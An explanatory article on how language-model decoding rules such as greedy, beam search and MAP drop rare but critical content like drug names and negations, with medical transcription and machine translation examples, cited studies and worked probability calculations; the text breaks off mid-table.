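# How the most probable output of a language model loses rare but crucial content

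## How a language model scores outputs and picks one

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Software that transcribes speech, translates, summarises documents or answers questions usually contains one. Given an input, the model scores the possible outputs, and a second procedure picks one to show the user. In transcription and translation, this procedure normally picks the output with the highest score, or one close to it. This works well for most words, but less well for words that are both rare and very important, such as the name of a drug.

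In 2016 an American doctor dictated "Rapamune 4 mg po daily", meaning four milligrams by mouth each day, and the speech recogniser wrote "Verapamil 4 mg po daily". Rapamune is a brand of sirolimus, a drug that keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney, whereas verapamil is a common medicine for high blood pressure and angina. The dose, route and frequency were correct, and the sentence reads as smoothly as the right one. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) gives the pair as an example of an error that could affect a patient's care.

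Newer products still make errors of this sort. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. In another case, the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which left the patient believing they had nerve damage.

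### Tokens and the product rule

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. A common word is often a single token, while a rare drug name may take several. At each position in the output, the model takes in the input (call it x: a recording, a sentence to translate, a question) together with the tokens written so far, and computes one score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

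p(token v) = exp(z_v) / (sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u)

The results add up to one. Since an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability, however small.

It makes sense to produce probabilities here instead of a single answer. The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that more than one written sequence can fit the same audio, especially when the speech is fast, noisy or full of specialist terms. The transcript therefore depends partly on the sound and partly on statistics about which words tend to occur together.

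To get from single tokens to a whole output y, the model multiplies. The probability of the output is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This is the product rule (the chain rule of probability). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the dictated line has only three tokens, each drug name is one token, and the model gives the following invented probabilities.

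| Output | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verapamil 4 mg | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.380 |
| Rapamune 4 mg | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.342 |

The remaining 0.278 is spread over everything else the model could write, such as "Verapamil 40 mg". The second column depends on the first, because the probability of "4" is 0.80 after one drug and 0.90 after the other. In practice, software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. For the first row, the sum is −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.051 = −0.967, which is the natural logarithm of 0.380 up to rounding.

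The probabilities come from maximum-likelihood training. The training data for a recogniser or translator are inputs paired with texts that people produced for them. At each position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token. A probability of 0.40 gives a penalty of 0.92, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the average penalty on a small random batch of examples, then repeats this with further batches. Every token counts once in that average, so a wrong drug name weighs no more than a wrong "daily", and rare words contribute few terms. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, adds that no term in the objective refers to the world. A text with a high probability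 is typical of the data but may not be correct.

### The model and the decoding rule

Training produces a distribution over outputs. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) defines a language model as a neural network that specifies a distribution p(y | x) over strings. The table above shows a small part of such a distribution, but it doesn't determine which row should go into the patient's record. The decoding rule is the procedure that makes this choice. Aboulalaâ calls the choice "a separate decision problem". Because it is separate, an engineer can change the rule without retraining the model, and two products built on the same model can return different texts for the same input.

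The most familiar rule is to return the mode, the output to which the model gives the highest probability, which in the example is "Verapamil 4 mg". Returning the mode, or an approximation to it, is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. The name is a slight misnomer, as Eikema and Aziz (2020) acknowledge in a footnote to *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* It comes from classifiers that update a prior by Bayes' rule, whereas a neural translation model computes p(y | x) directly and has no prior over outputs.

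Finding the mode exactly is usually infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, and no computer can go through them all, so systems approximate the mode.

Greedy decoding is the simplest approximation. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the decoder appends the most probable one to the output. This repeats until the most probable token is a special one that marks the end. In the example, greedy decoding produces "Verapamil" (0.50 against 0.40), then "4", then "mg". It is fast, but it never revises a token, so all later choices are conditioned on "Verapamil".

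Greedy decoding can therefore miss the mode, the most probable whole output. Doctors usually prescribe oral verapamil in doses of 40 mg or more, so a better model might give "4" a lower probability after "Verapamil", say 0.60 instead of 0.80. The whole output "Verapamil 4 mg" would then have probability 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.285, less than the 0.342 for "Rapamune 4 mg". The dose is evidence that the drug is Rapamune, but greedy decoding still writes "Verapamil" because it chooses the drug before the dose.

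Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width, k. It extends each partial output by every token in the vocabulary, scores each extension by adding the new token's log probability to a running total, and keeps the k best. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes discarding the rest as pruning a tree of possible texts. With a beam width of one, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

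With a width of two and the probabilities in the table, beam search keeps "Verapamil" (0.50) and "Rapamune" (0.40) after the first step. After the second, it keeps "Verapamil 4" (0.40) and "Rapamune 4" (0.36) and drops "Verapamil 40" and everything below it. After the third, the two candidates have probabilities of 0.380 and 0.342, so the search returns the Verapamil transcript and discards the correct one, which was in second place at every step. If the probability of "4" after "Verapamil" were 0.60 instead, the two candidates would change places at the second step, and beam search would return "Rapamune 4 mg", while greedy decoding would not.

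Beam search has no guarantee of finding the mode either. It ranks partial outputs by their probability so far, with at best a rough allowance for what is still to come, so it may prune an output that starts with improbable tokens but would have had a high probability overall. Because every extra token lowers an output's probability, the raw score favours short outputs, and many systems correct for this by dividing the total log-probability by some power of the length before comparing candidates. These systems are then searching for something near the mode rather than strictly the mode itself. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, nonetheless class beam search among the MAP methods, because these methods all try to recover the most probable output.

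Ancestral sampling draws each token at random from the model's own unaltered probabilities, rather than looking for a maximum. Aboulalaâ pictures a dart thrown at a line of length one, with every point equally likely to be hit. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. For the first token of the example, a dart between 0 and 0.50 gives "Verapamil", one between 0.50 and 0.90 gives "Rapamune", and one above 0.90 gives some other word. The program appends the chosen token, the model computes new probabilities given that token, and the program draws again. The method is called "ancestral" because it draws each token after the earlier ones on which it depends.

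By the product rule, a text drawn this way is an exact draw from p(y | x). Over many repetitions, "Rapamune 4 mg" would appear about 34% of the time and "Verapamil 4 mg" about 38%. Ancestral sampling is therefore a good way to find out which texts a model assigns high probability. Its obvious drawback for filling in a prescription is that the answer depends on chance. Eikema and Aziz do not count it as a decision rule. They use samples to examine the model and as input to decision rules.

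Products use different methods for different tasks. Researchers designed beam search for translation, speech recognition and summarisation, where the input largely determines what the output should be. According to Aboulalaâ, chat systems had abandoned beam search by 2026. They sample instead, usually after removing the least likely tokens.

### What counts as a good output

A rule for choosing needs some idea of what it is trying to achieve, and the usual way to write that idea down is a utility: a number u(y, r) that says how good the output y is if some other text r is the correct one. The crudest utility is 1 when the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows r when the system is running, but the model supplies a probability for each possible r, and so one can compute an average:

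average utility of y = sum over r of p(r | x) × u(y, r)

With the all-or-nothing utility, every term in this sum is zero except the one where r equals y, which leaves p(y | x). The output with the highest average utility is then the mode. So MAP decoding is the right rule for someone who cares only whether the whole text is exactly correct, and who considers a missing comma as bad as the wrong drug. Few readers of medical notes judge mistakes that way. Other utilities give partial credit or penalize some mistakes more than others. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses such a utility to score each candidate against samples from the model, and returns the one with the highest average.

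The mistakes that should be penalised most heavily are those in critical items. A critical item is a word or phrase, often rare, whose loss or change alters what the reader should believe or do, such as a drug name, a dose, a number, a person's name or a negation. Zhou and colleagues similarly define a clinically significant error as any error that could plausibly change how someone interprets a note and so affect the patient's future care, whether directly or through such things as billing mistakes. The change can be small. In their examples, "inadequate evaluation" became "adequate evaluation", "the patient disagreed" became "the patient did agree", and a list of four allergies shrank to one, yellow dye. In a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, the recogniser left out "PRN" (as needed), and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor who signed the note put it back. Some critical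 items are common words. The recogniser inserted "no" in "no distal biliary obstruction", although the doctor never said it.

The standard measure of a speech recogniser pays no attention to any of this. Word error rate (WER) compares the output with a correct transcript, finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and divides by length:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / (words in the correct transcript)

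A hundred-word transcript whose only mistake is "Verapamil" in place of "Rapamune" has a word error rate (WER) of 1%. A second transcript that gets the drug right but has "the" in place of "a" four times has a WER of 4%, so it ranks as worse. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who says there is some extra bleeding, where the transcript has "isn't" in place of "is". That substitution reverses the meaning, but it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the WER of a 500-word consultation.

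The same thing happens when one averages over a whole test set. Leave insertions aside and let critical items make up a share c of the words. Then

WER = c × (error rate on critical items) + (1 − c) × (error rate on all other words)

If c is 1%, a recogniser that goes from getting every critical item right to getting half of them wrong raises its WER by only half a percentage point. Getting about one more ordinary word in 200 right would cancel that increase. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) makes this point about everyday dictation, where names are such a small part of the text that a system can get many of them wrong and still have a low WER. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. WER also gives partial credit for such errors. If the doctor says "insulin glargine" and the transcript has "insulin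 lispro", a different and much faster-acting insulin, WER counts one of the two words as correct.

### Model errors and decision errors

When a critical item is missing, the wrong text alone is not enough to identify the cause. For example, two recognisers could both write "Verapamil 4 mg". The first has the probabilities in the table, with 0.342 on the correct text. The second gives the correct text a probability of 0.001, perhaps because the name rarely appeared in its training data.

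The second recogniser has made a model error, which means the model gives the correct content little probability. Ancestral sampling would produce that content about once in a thousand draws, and a rule that uses only the model's probabilities has no good basis for choosing it over the many other unlikely texts. Fixing this takes better training or outside information, such as a list of the drugs the patient already takes. The first recogniser has made a decision error, because the correct content has substantial probability but the rule for choosing the output discards it. With the same model and audio, a different rule might have saved the drug name, or at least flagged it for someone to check. Greedy decoding's failure in the variant with the unusual dose is also a decision error, and a clearer one, because the correct text was the mode and the search missed it.

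There is no sharp line between the two kinds of error, because "substantial" is a matter of degree. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can test which kind occurred by using the product rule to compute the probability of the correct text. That product is tiny for any long text, so it makes more sense to check the probability of the critical item itself, or the share of samples that contain it. Eikema and Aziz argue that translation researchers had often skipped this step and blamed the model or its training for faults they found in beam search's output. The Rapamune line could be either kind of error, since the published example gives the recogniser's words but not its probabilities.

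## Why the most probable output can leave out what the model thinks is likely

A system that returns the most probable output can make a decision error even when its search is perfect. The correct content may have so many possible wordings that none of them is the most probable output. Or it may always be the second most probable option, and so never appear in the output. Two examples with invented numbers show how this works.

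### Paraphrases that split the probability

Suppose a language model translates the label of a medicine that is dangerous to take with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model divides its probability among seven outputs.

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| Take this with warfarin | 0.16 |
| Do not take this with warfarin | 0.14 |
| Don't take this with warfarin | 0.14 |
| Never take this with warfarin | 0.14 |
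| Avoid taking this with warfarin | 0.14 |
| You must not take this with warfarin | 0.14 |
| Warfarin and this medicine do not mix | 0.14 |

The most probable output is "Take this with warfarin". But the six negated outputs have a probability of 0.14 each, or 0.84 in total, so under the model the label is about five times as likely to be a warning as an instruction. MAP decoding still picks the instruction because it compares the probabilities of individual texts and doesn't add up those of the six warnings.

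How many paraphrases does it take for this to happen? Let the correct meaning have total probability P, divided equally among m wordings, and let a rival meaning with the remaining 1 − P have only one wording. The rival is the mode when

1 − P > P/m, or equivalently m > P/(1 − P)

In the example, P/(1 − P) is 5.25, so six wordings of the warning are enough for the mode to leave it out. With five, each would have probability 0.168 and the mode would be a warning. If the model were 99% sure of the warning, it would take a hundred wordings, but a sentence of ordinary length can easily have that many acceptable translations.

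Greedy decoding, though cruder, sometimes does better here than an exact search for the mode. If all six warnings began with "Do not", the first token "Do" would have probability 0.84, so greedy decoding would choose it and go on to write a warning. The exact search would still return "Take this with warfarin".

### A less common word that never comes first

The other example involves no paraphrases. A speech recogniser has to choose between two drug names that sound alike, one common and one rare. In each of 1,000 similar recordings, it gives the common name a probability of 0.7 and the rare name 0.3. Suppose the model is calibrated, which means that things to which it gives a probability of 0.3 turn out to be true 30% of the time. Then the doctor said the rare name in about 300 of the recordings. MAP decoding writes the common name all 1,000 times, so it makes about 300 errors, all of them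 affecting patients who take the rare drug.

No rule that uses only these probabilities can make fewer errors than the mode. Ancestral sampling would write the rare name about 300 times, but at random, so it would be right in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of recordings and wrong in 420. It would get 90 of the 300 rare cases right, but it would also get 210 of the common ones wrong. However, all of the mode's errors are on the rare drug, so someone who read only the transcripts would conclude that nobody takes it.

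In a long text the same effect builds up from word to word. Aboulalaâ illustrates it with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. 100 actual tosses usually include around ten tails. Any particular sequence with ten tails is billions of times less probable than 100 heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so together they are far more probable. If tails stand for rare words, the mode is a text with no rare words, which the model would almost never produce by sampling. Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the sequences with roughly the expected mix of heads and tails.

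### Rare words in translation

Researchers first studied these effects closely in machine translation. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment much like the example of the two drugs. They picked ten words that each occurred between 3,000 and 7,000 times in the translations of a training set, and replaced every occurrence with one of two substitutes, chosen at random at a fixed rate. They then trained a new model on the altered data and counted how often each substitute appeared in its output. Samples from the model closely matched the rate at every setting. Beam search produced the less common substitute too rarely and the more common one too often. The samples showed that the model had learned the right proportions, so the loss came from the decoding rule.

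Much the same was true of ordinary words. On 300,000 sentences from an English–French training set, samples used words about as often as the human translations did, whereas beam search overused frequent words and underused rarer ones. The exception was extremely rare words, which samples also underused. This shortfall in the samples is a model error, and more data seems to reduce it. For the rarest group of words, beam search fell short of the human translations by nearly 1.5% with a small English–German model, but by only 0.4% with the English–French model, which was trained on about a hundred times as much data.

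The same study measured how thinly the model spreads its probability. After 10,000 samples for each sentence, the translations drawn covered on average only 24.9% of the total probability. Some of this spread reflects real variation in human translations. One sentence, about a president cutting off a speaker, occurs almost 800 times in the training data with 36 different translations, and the model's probabilities for these were close to their actual frequencies. But the model also divides its probability among more wordings than human translators use, which makes it easier for an unwanted output to be the most probable. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of translations into French using BLEU, a score out of 100 for the words and short phrases that two texts share. Two human translations of the same sentence scored 44.5 on average, while two samples from the model scored only 28.6.

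### Exact search and the empty translation

The results so far come from beam search, which often misses the mode. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to compute the mode itself. Every added token lowers an output's probability, so the search can drop any partial output that is already less probable than the best complete output found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne started with the beam search result and explored the remaining possibilities one branch at a time. This was too slow for a product but fast enough to run on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English-to-German translation model.

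| Search method | Missed the mode | Empty output | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | none | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | none | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | never | 51.8% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the token that marks the end. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, it was almost always empty. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find the most probable one, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

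Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the exact search with a Chinese–English model and found that the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. They also searched for the most probable output of each given length. Their example is a headline that a human translated as "Thailand Bomb Blasts At Tourist Hotspots Kill Four". The last column below converts their log-probabilities.

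| Length in tokens | Most probable output | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | −9.77 | 1 in 17,500 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 | 1 in 31,900 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | −10.63 | 1 in 41,400 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 | 1 in 14,800 |

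The most probable output is the empty one, with a probability of less than one in two thousand. As with "Take this with warfarin", it ranks first because there is only one way to write it, while there are thousands of ways to report the bombing. The most probable non-empty output in the table is "Four people died", which leaves out both the bomb and the country.

### How much of the probability the mode represents

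Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz disagreed. To test this, they drew 1,000 ancestral samples for every sentence. They trained models between English and German, with 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and two languages with much less data, Nepali and Sinhala. They tested each model both on text like its training data and on separate test sets.

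| | All languages, text like the training data | German, test set | Nepali and Sinhala, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of probability that 1,000 samples cover | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam search output is among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, a user of beam search would usually receive a translation that the model did not produce once in 1,000 samples. For up to 87.3% of the sentences in one of these sets, all 1,000 samples were different, so no translation stood out. Empty translations were also rare, appearing for at most a third of the sentences in any test, and then only about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples. Such a model gives very little probability to the translation being empty, so the empty output is mostly a decision error in the terms used here.

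Eikema and Aziz also compared the samples as a group with human translations, using sentence length and the frequencies of single words, adjacent word pairs, and word pairs that occur in the same order with others in between. In most cases the samples came close to the human translations. Beam search outputs were usually too short, and for nearly all the word statistics they resembled the training data least. This supports the view that the model's probabilities give rare words roughly the right frequency and that beam search filters them out. On average, though, single samples scored worse as translations than beam search outputs.

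### The beam search curse and length normalisation

If the mode is a poor translation, a more thorough search should make translations worse, and beyond a certain point it does. Researchers call this the beam search curse. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) summarizes the usual finding that a beam width of about three to five gives better results than greedy decoding, but quality declines when the beam is too wide. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, widening the beam from 10 to 100 made decoding ten times slower and reduced the share of sentences for which the search missed the mode only from 57.7% to 53.6%. BLEU still fell because the translations became too short.

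Another cause is copying in the training data. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of their training pairs the "translation" was largely a copy of the source sentence. The trained model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, about equal to the rate of copies in the data, but after three copied words it gave further copying a probability close to 1. A wide beam keeps the copy past the first word, where a narrow beam would drop it, and from then on the copy loses almost no probability while genuine translations lose some at every word. The share of copies in the English–French output rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam width of 20. In a separate test, adding 1% of copies to clean training data lowered the BLEU score by 3.3 points at that width. Without copies in the training data, a wider beam improved the translations.

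The curse also affects fewer sentences than the averages might suggest. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that beam search showed the curse or missed a higher-scoring output in less than 30% of test sentences. But for most sentences, the human translation had a lower probability than the beam search output, even with a model that was 95% accurate. The paper concluded that searching for even more probable outputs is not a promising way to improve translation.

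The standard remedy for short outputs is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. For the Thai headline, the empty output is a single end token, so its score stays at −7.91. "Four people died" gets −9.22/4 = −2.3, and the twelve-token translation gets −9.60/12 = −0.8, which is now the best score. On a subset of shorter searches that Stahlberg and Byrne could complete, normalisation raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Beam search with a width of 10 and no normalisation scored 37.0, so exact search still brought no benefit even when its outputs were the right length.

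Normalisation adjusts for length regardless of which words matter. It would fix the warfarin label only because a negation usually makes an output longer, which gives it a larger divisor. For the same reason, it would favour a "not" that nobody said. It wouldn't change the ranking of two drug names with the same number of tokens.

### When the mode is a good choice

The mode works well when an input has only one or two acceptable outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction, using the same type of neural network for both. They measured a sentence's ambiguity by collecting several human translations or corrections of it, counting the word changes needed to turn one into another, and dividing the average count by the average length. Translation was much more ambiguous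 by this measure.

In translation, quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, and even a width of 500 failed to find the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. In grammar correction, quality levelled off at a width of about 10 and did not drop, and wider beams always found the most probable output, which held 40% of the probability on average. Within translation, the more the human translators disagreed about a sentence, the less probability the model's 100 most probable outputs held together.

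Word-for-word transcription is more like grammar correction than translation, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper concentrates its probability on few transcripts. The warfarin problem should therefore be milder in transcription. The problem with the two drugs remains, because it can occur without paraphrases. A model that assigns probability 0.7 to one transcript and 0.3 to another has a highly concentrated distribution, but its mode is still wrong in 300 recordings out of 1,000.

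Yoshida and colleagues defend the mode on different grounds, arguing that a bad mode is no evidence of a bad model, since a little repetitive noise in the training data is enough to produce one. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. With the same 10 bad outputs, the mode is then good only if ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is less noise than any real dataset has.

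They instead search for the most probable output that meets a condition, such as having a certain length. With the Chinese–English model, the most probable outputs of a sufficient length were nearly always fluent and relevant, as in the Thai example. They could run exact searches only up to 12 tokens. For longer outputs, they trained a classifier to estimate during beam search whether a partial text would meet the condition. They also gave instructions to LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta that had not been trained to follow them. Human raters preferred the results of the classifier-guided search in 55.0% of cases and those of plain beam search in 30.5%.

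The mode even has an advantage over sampling when the noise in the training data is varied. If one word in ten has a spelling mistake, a sample of 100 words will contain about ten mistakes, while the mode will contain none. These conditions can keep the mode from being empty or repetitive, but they would not exclude the dangerous label "Take this with warfarin", which is fluent, on topic and of reasonable length. To exclude it, someone would need a condition about its meaning, such as "contains a warning", and would have to know in advance that the source contains one.

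### Measurements on current language models

Large language models still have bad modes, although later training makes some of them rarer. Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode of LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and conversations. The prompts with an empty mode tended to be open-ended, while those where LLaMA's mode was a proper answer were mostly factual questions with a single answer.

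More recent work has measured how concentrated the distributions have become. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, computed a branching factor, which is the effective number of choices for the next token:

B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and N is the number of tokens. If every token were chosen from five equally likely options, B would be 5. In Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant reduced B by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, B could fall from 12 to 1.2, which leaves hardly any choice. With such a model, the mode and a random sample will often agree, so changing the decoding rule makes less difference. If the correct item lost its probability during that training, its absence from the output is now a model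 error.

For short factual answers, how concentrated the probability is varies a great deal between questions. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions. With ten samples per question, 30% to 50% of the shorter answers were duplicates. But the ten outputs from beam search held more than 84% of the probability for only 22.7% of the questions. For the other questions, a considerable share of the probability may lie on answers that even a beam of ten does not show.

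Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested eight decoding methods on Qwen and Olmo models, using six sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming. Across different questions, answers with a higher probability were usually correct more often, so probability helps to tell which questions a model can answer. Among answers to the same question, however, there was no consistent relationship, and settings that produced more probable answers raised accuracy about as often as they lowered it. The second result is the relevant one for decoding, because a decoding rule always has to choose among answers to the same question.

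*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports a compatible result from a small Qwen model that answered each of 1,500 problems 100 times. A very low probability strongly suggested a bad answer, but above a certain level, probability was a poor guide to quality. The paper recommends using probability to filter out bad answers rather than maximising it.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a statistical explanation for why more search can do harm. Suppose a score equals the true quality of a candidate plus random noise of size σ, and the one correct candidate is better than the others by Δ. Among n candidates, the luckiest of the n − 1 wrong ones gains roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from noise alone. Searching helps only while Δ is larger than this bonus, which gives a limit of

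n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, and 16 if Δ is 2.33 times σ. Dalal and colleagues tested this on 5,975 reasoning questions with three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their beam search kept or dropped whole steps of reasoning, not single tokens. When the score was the model's own confidence in the text, going from one beam to four left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9. When a separate model trained to judge each step provided the score, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

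Beam search is still useful where the input determines most of the output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends it for translation and summarisation, where the length is fairly predictable. In translation with large language models, *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam width of 5 consistently gave better quality than sampling from a truncated distribution. However, these comparisons use average quality or accuracy, and a method can improve both while leaving out more drug names. They also come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

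### Using samples to tell the two kinds of error apart

When an output lacks a critical item, sampling can show whether the model or the decoding rule caused the omission. Among many outputs drawn for the same input by ancestral sampling, the fraction containing the correct item, in any wording, estimates the probability that the model gives to it. A substantial fraction points to a decision error, while a fraction near zero points to a model error.

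For the warfarin label, about 84 of 100 samples would contain a warning, which makes the cause obvious. For the rare drug, about 30 of 100 would contain the name. The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples, so the count would usually fall between 25 and 35. If the model gave the name a probability of 0.001 instead, 100 samples would have a 90% chance of not containing it. As a rule of thumb, if an item doesn't appear in n samples, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n, which is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,000.

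Samples must be counted by meaning, because counting exact matches would repeat the mistake of MAP decoding and treat the six warnings as six unrelated outputs. The samples must also be drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities. With the truncated sampling that most chat systems use, a drug name with a probability of 2% could disappear from every sample, and its absence would look like a model error. For short answers, where samples are often duplicates, it is more efficient to use the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, who list the outputs of beam search and weight each one by its probability.

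The test requires someone to know the correct answer, so it can diagnose a system but can't correct an output by itself. It also measures only what the model is likely to write, and the model may recognise correct answers that it is unlikely to write. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet scored that answer above every incorrect candidate. These are model errors by the definition used here, but the model still contains the information, and a system that got the correct candidate from another source could use it.

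## How training lowers the probability of rare content

A different decoding rule can recover a drug name only if the model already gives that name a reasonable probability. That probability comes from training, which for most systems starts with maximum likelihood. Chat assistants and reasoning models are then trained further, often including reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. Rare content can lose probability at either stage, for different reasons.

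### What maximum likelihood aims for

Maximum likelihood does not in itself favour the common answer. In the earlier example of two similar-sounding drug names, the doctor says the common one in 70% of recordings and the rare one in 30%. If the model gives the rare name a probability of p each time, the average penalty is −0.7 ln(1 − p) − 0.3 ln p, which is lowest when p is 0.3, the rare name's actual frequency.

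| Probability of the rare name | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 |
| 0.1 | 0.765 |
| 0.01 | 1.389 |
| 0 | infinite |

The penalty is lowest at 0.3, the true share. The same holds for any number of outputs. If q is the distribution of the data and p that of the model, then

average penalty = H(q) + KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = sum over y of q(y) × ln(q(y)/p(y))

H(q) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The other term is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising this divergence, and that the divergence heavily penalises a model for dropping a group of outputs that occur in the data. If the group's share is a in the data and b in the model,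 the divergence is at least a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which grows without limit as b approaches zero.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, derived the matching result for models that learn to find paths through a network. At the optimum, the probability of each next step equals its share of the training examples with the same current position and destination. If the data contain no example of a particular combination of position and destination, any probabilities are equally good. This matters for rare content because the training data may well contain no example of a rare drug in an unusual sentence.

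### Few examples, averaging and limited capacity

The optimal model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, which can differ from those in the world. If a name makes up one token in 100,000, a training set of 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so they run short of examples only for much rarer names. Recordings with accurate transcripts are far scarcer than text.

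Averaging the loss over all tokens also hides errors on rare words. If a model halves the probability of this name, which occurs once per 100,000 tokens, the loss at each occurrence rises by ln 2, or 0.69, but the average rises by only ln 2/100,000, or about 0.000007. The word "the" makes up roughly 5% of English text, so raising its probability from 0.50000 to 0.50007 at each occurrence would cancel the increase. Even dividing the name's probability by 1,000 would add only about 0.00007 to the average, too little to show up in a loss reported to three decimal places.

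With unlimited data, parameters and training time, a model could learn the correct probabilities of both "the" and a rare drug name. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and engineers stop training when the average loss has almost stopped falling. At that point, the model's probabilities for rare names may still be far from correct. Wang and colleagues observed this on a small scale when they trained a model on moves in a block-stacking puzzle. Every permitted move occurred at least once in the data, but the model failed to learn some of them properly, especially the infrequent ones.

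### Measurements on rare words, numbers and names

Early neural translators had a reputation for handling rare words badly. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested this on German–English news by comparing a neural system with an older statistical one that assembled translations from stored phrases.

| | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all words | 70.3% | 70.1% |
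| Correct, words seen once in training | 52.2% | 48.6% |
| Correct, words never seen | 60.1% | 53.2% |
| Words dropped from the translation | 5.9% | 3.5% |

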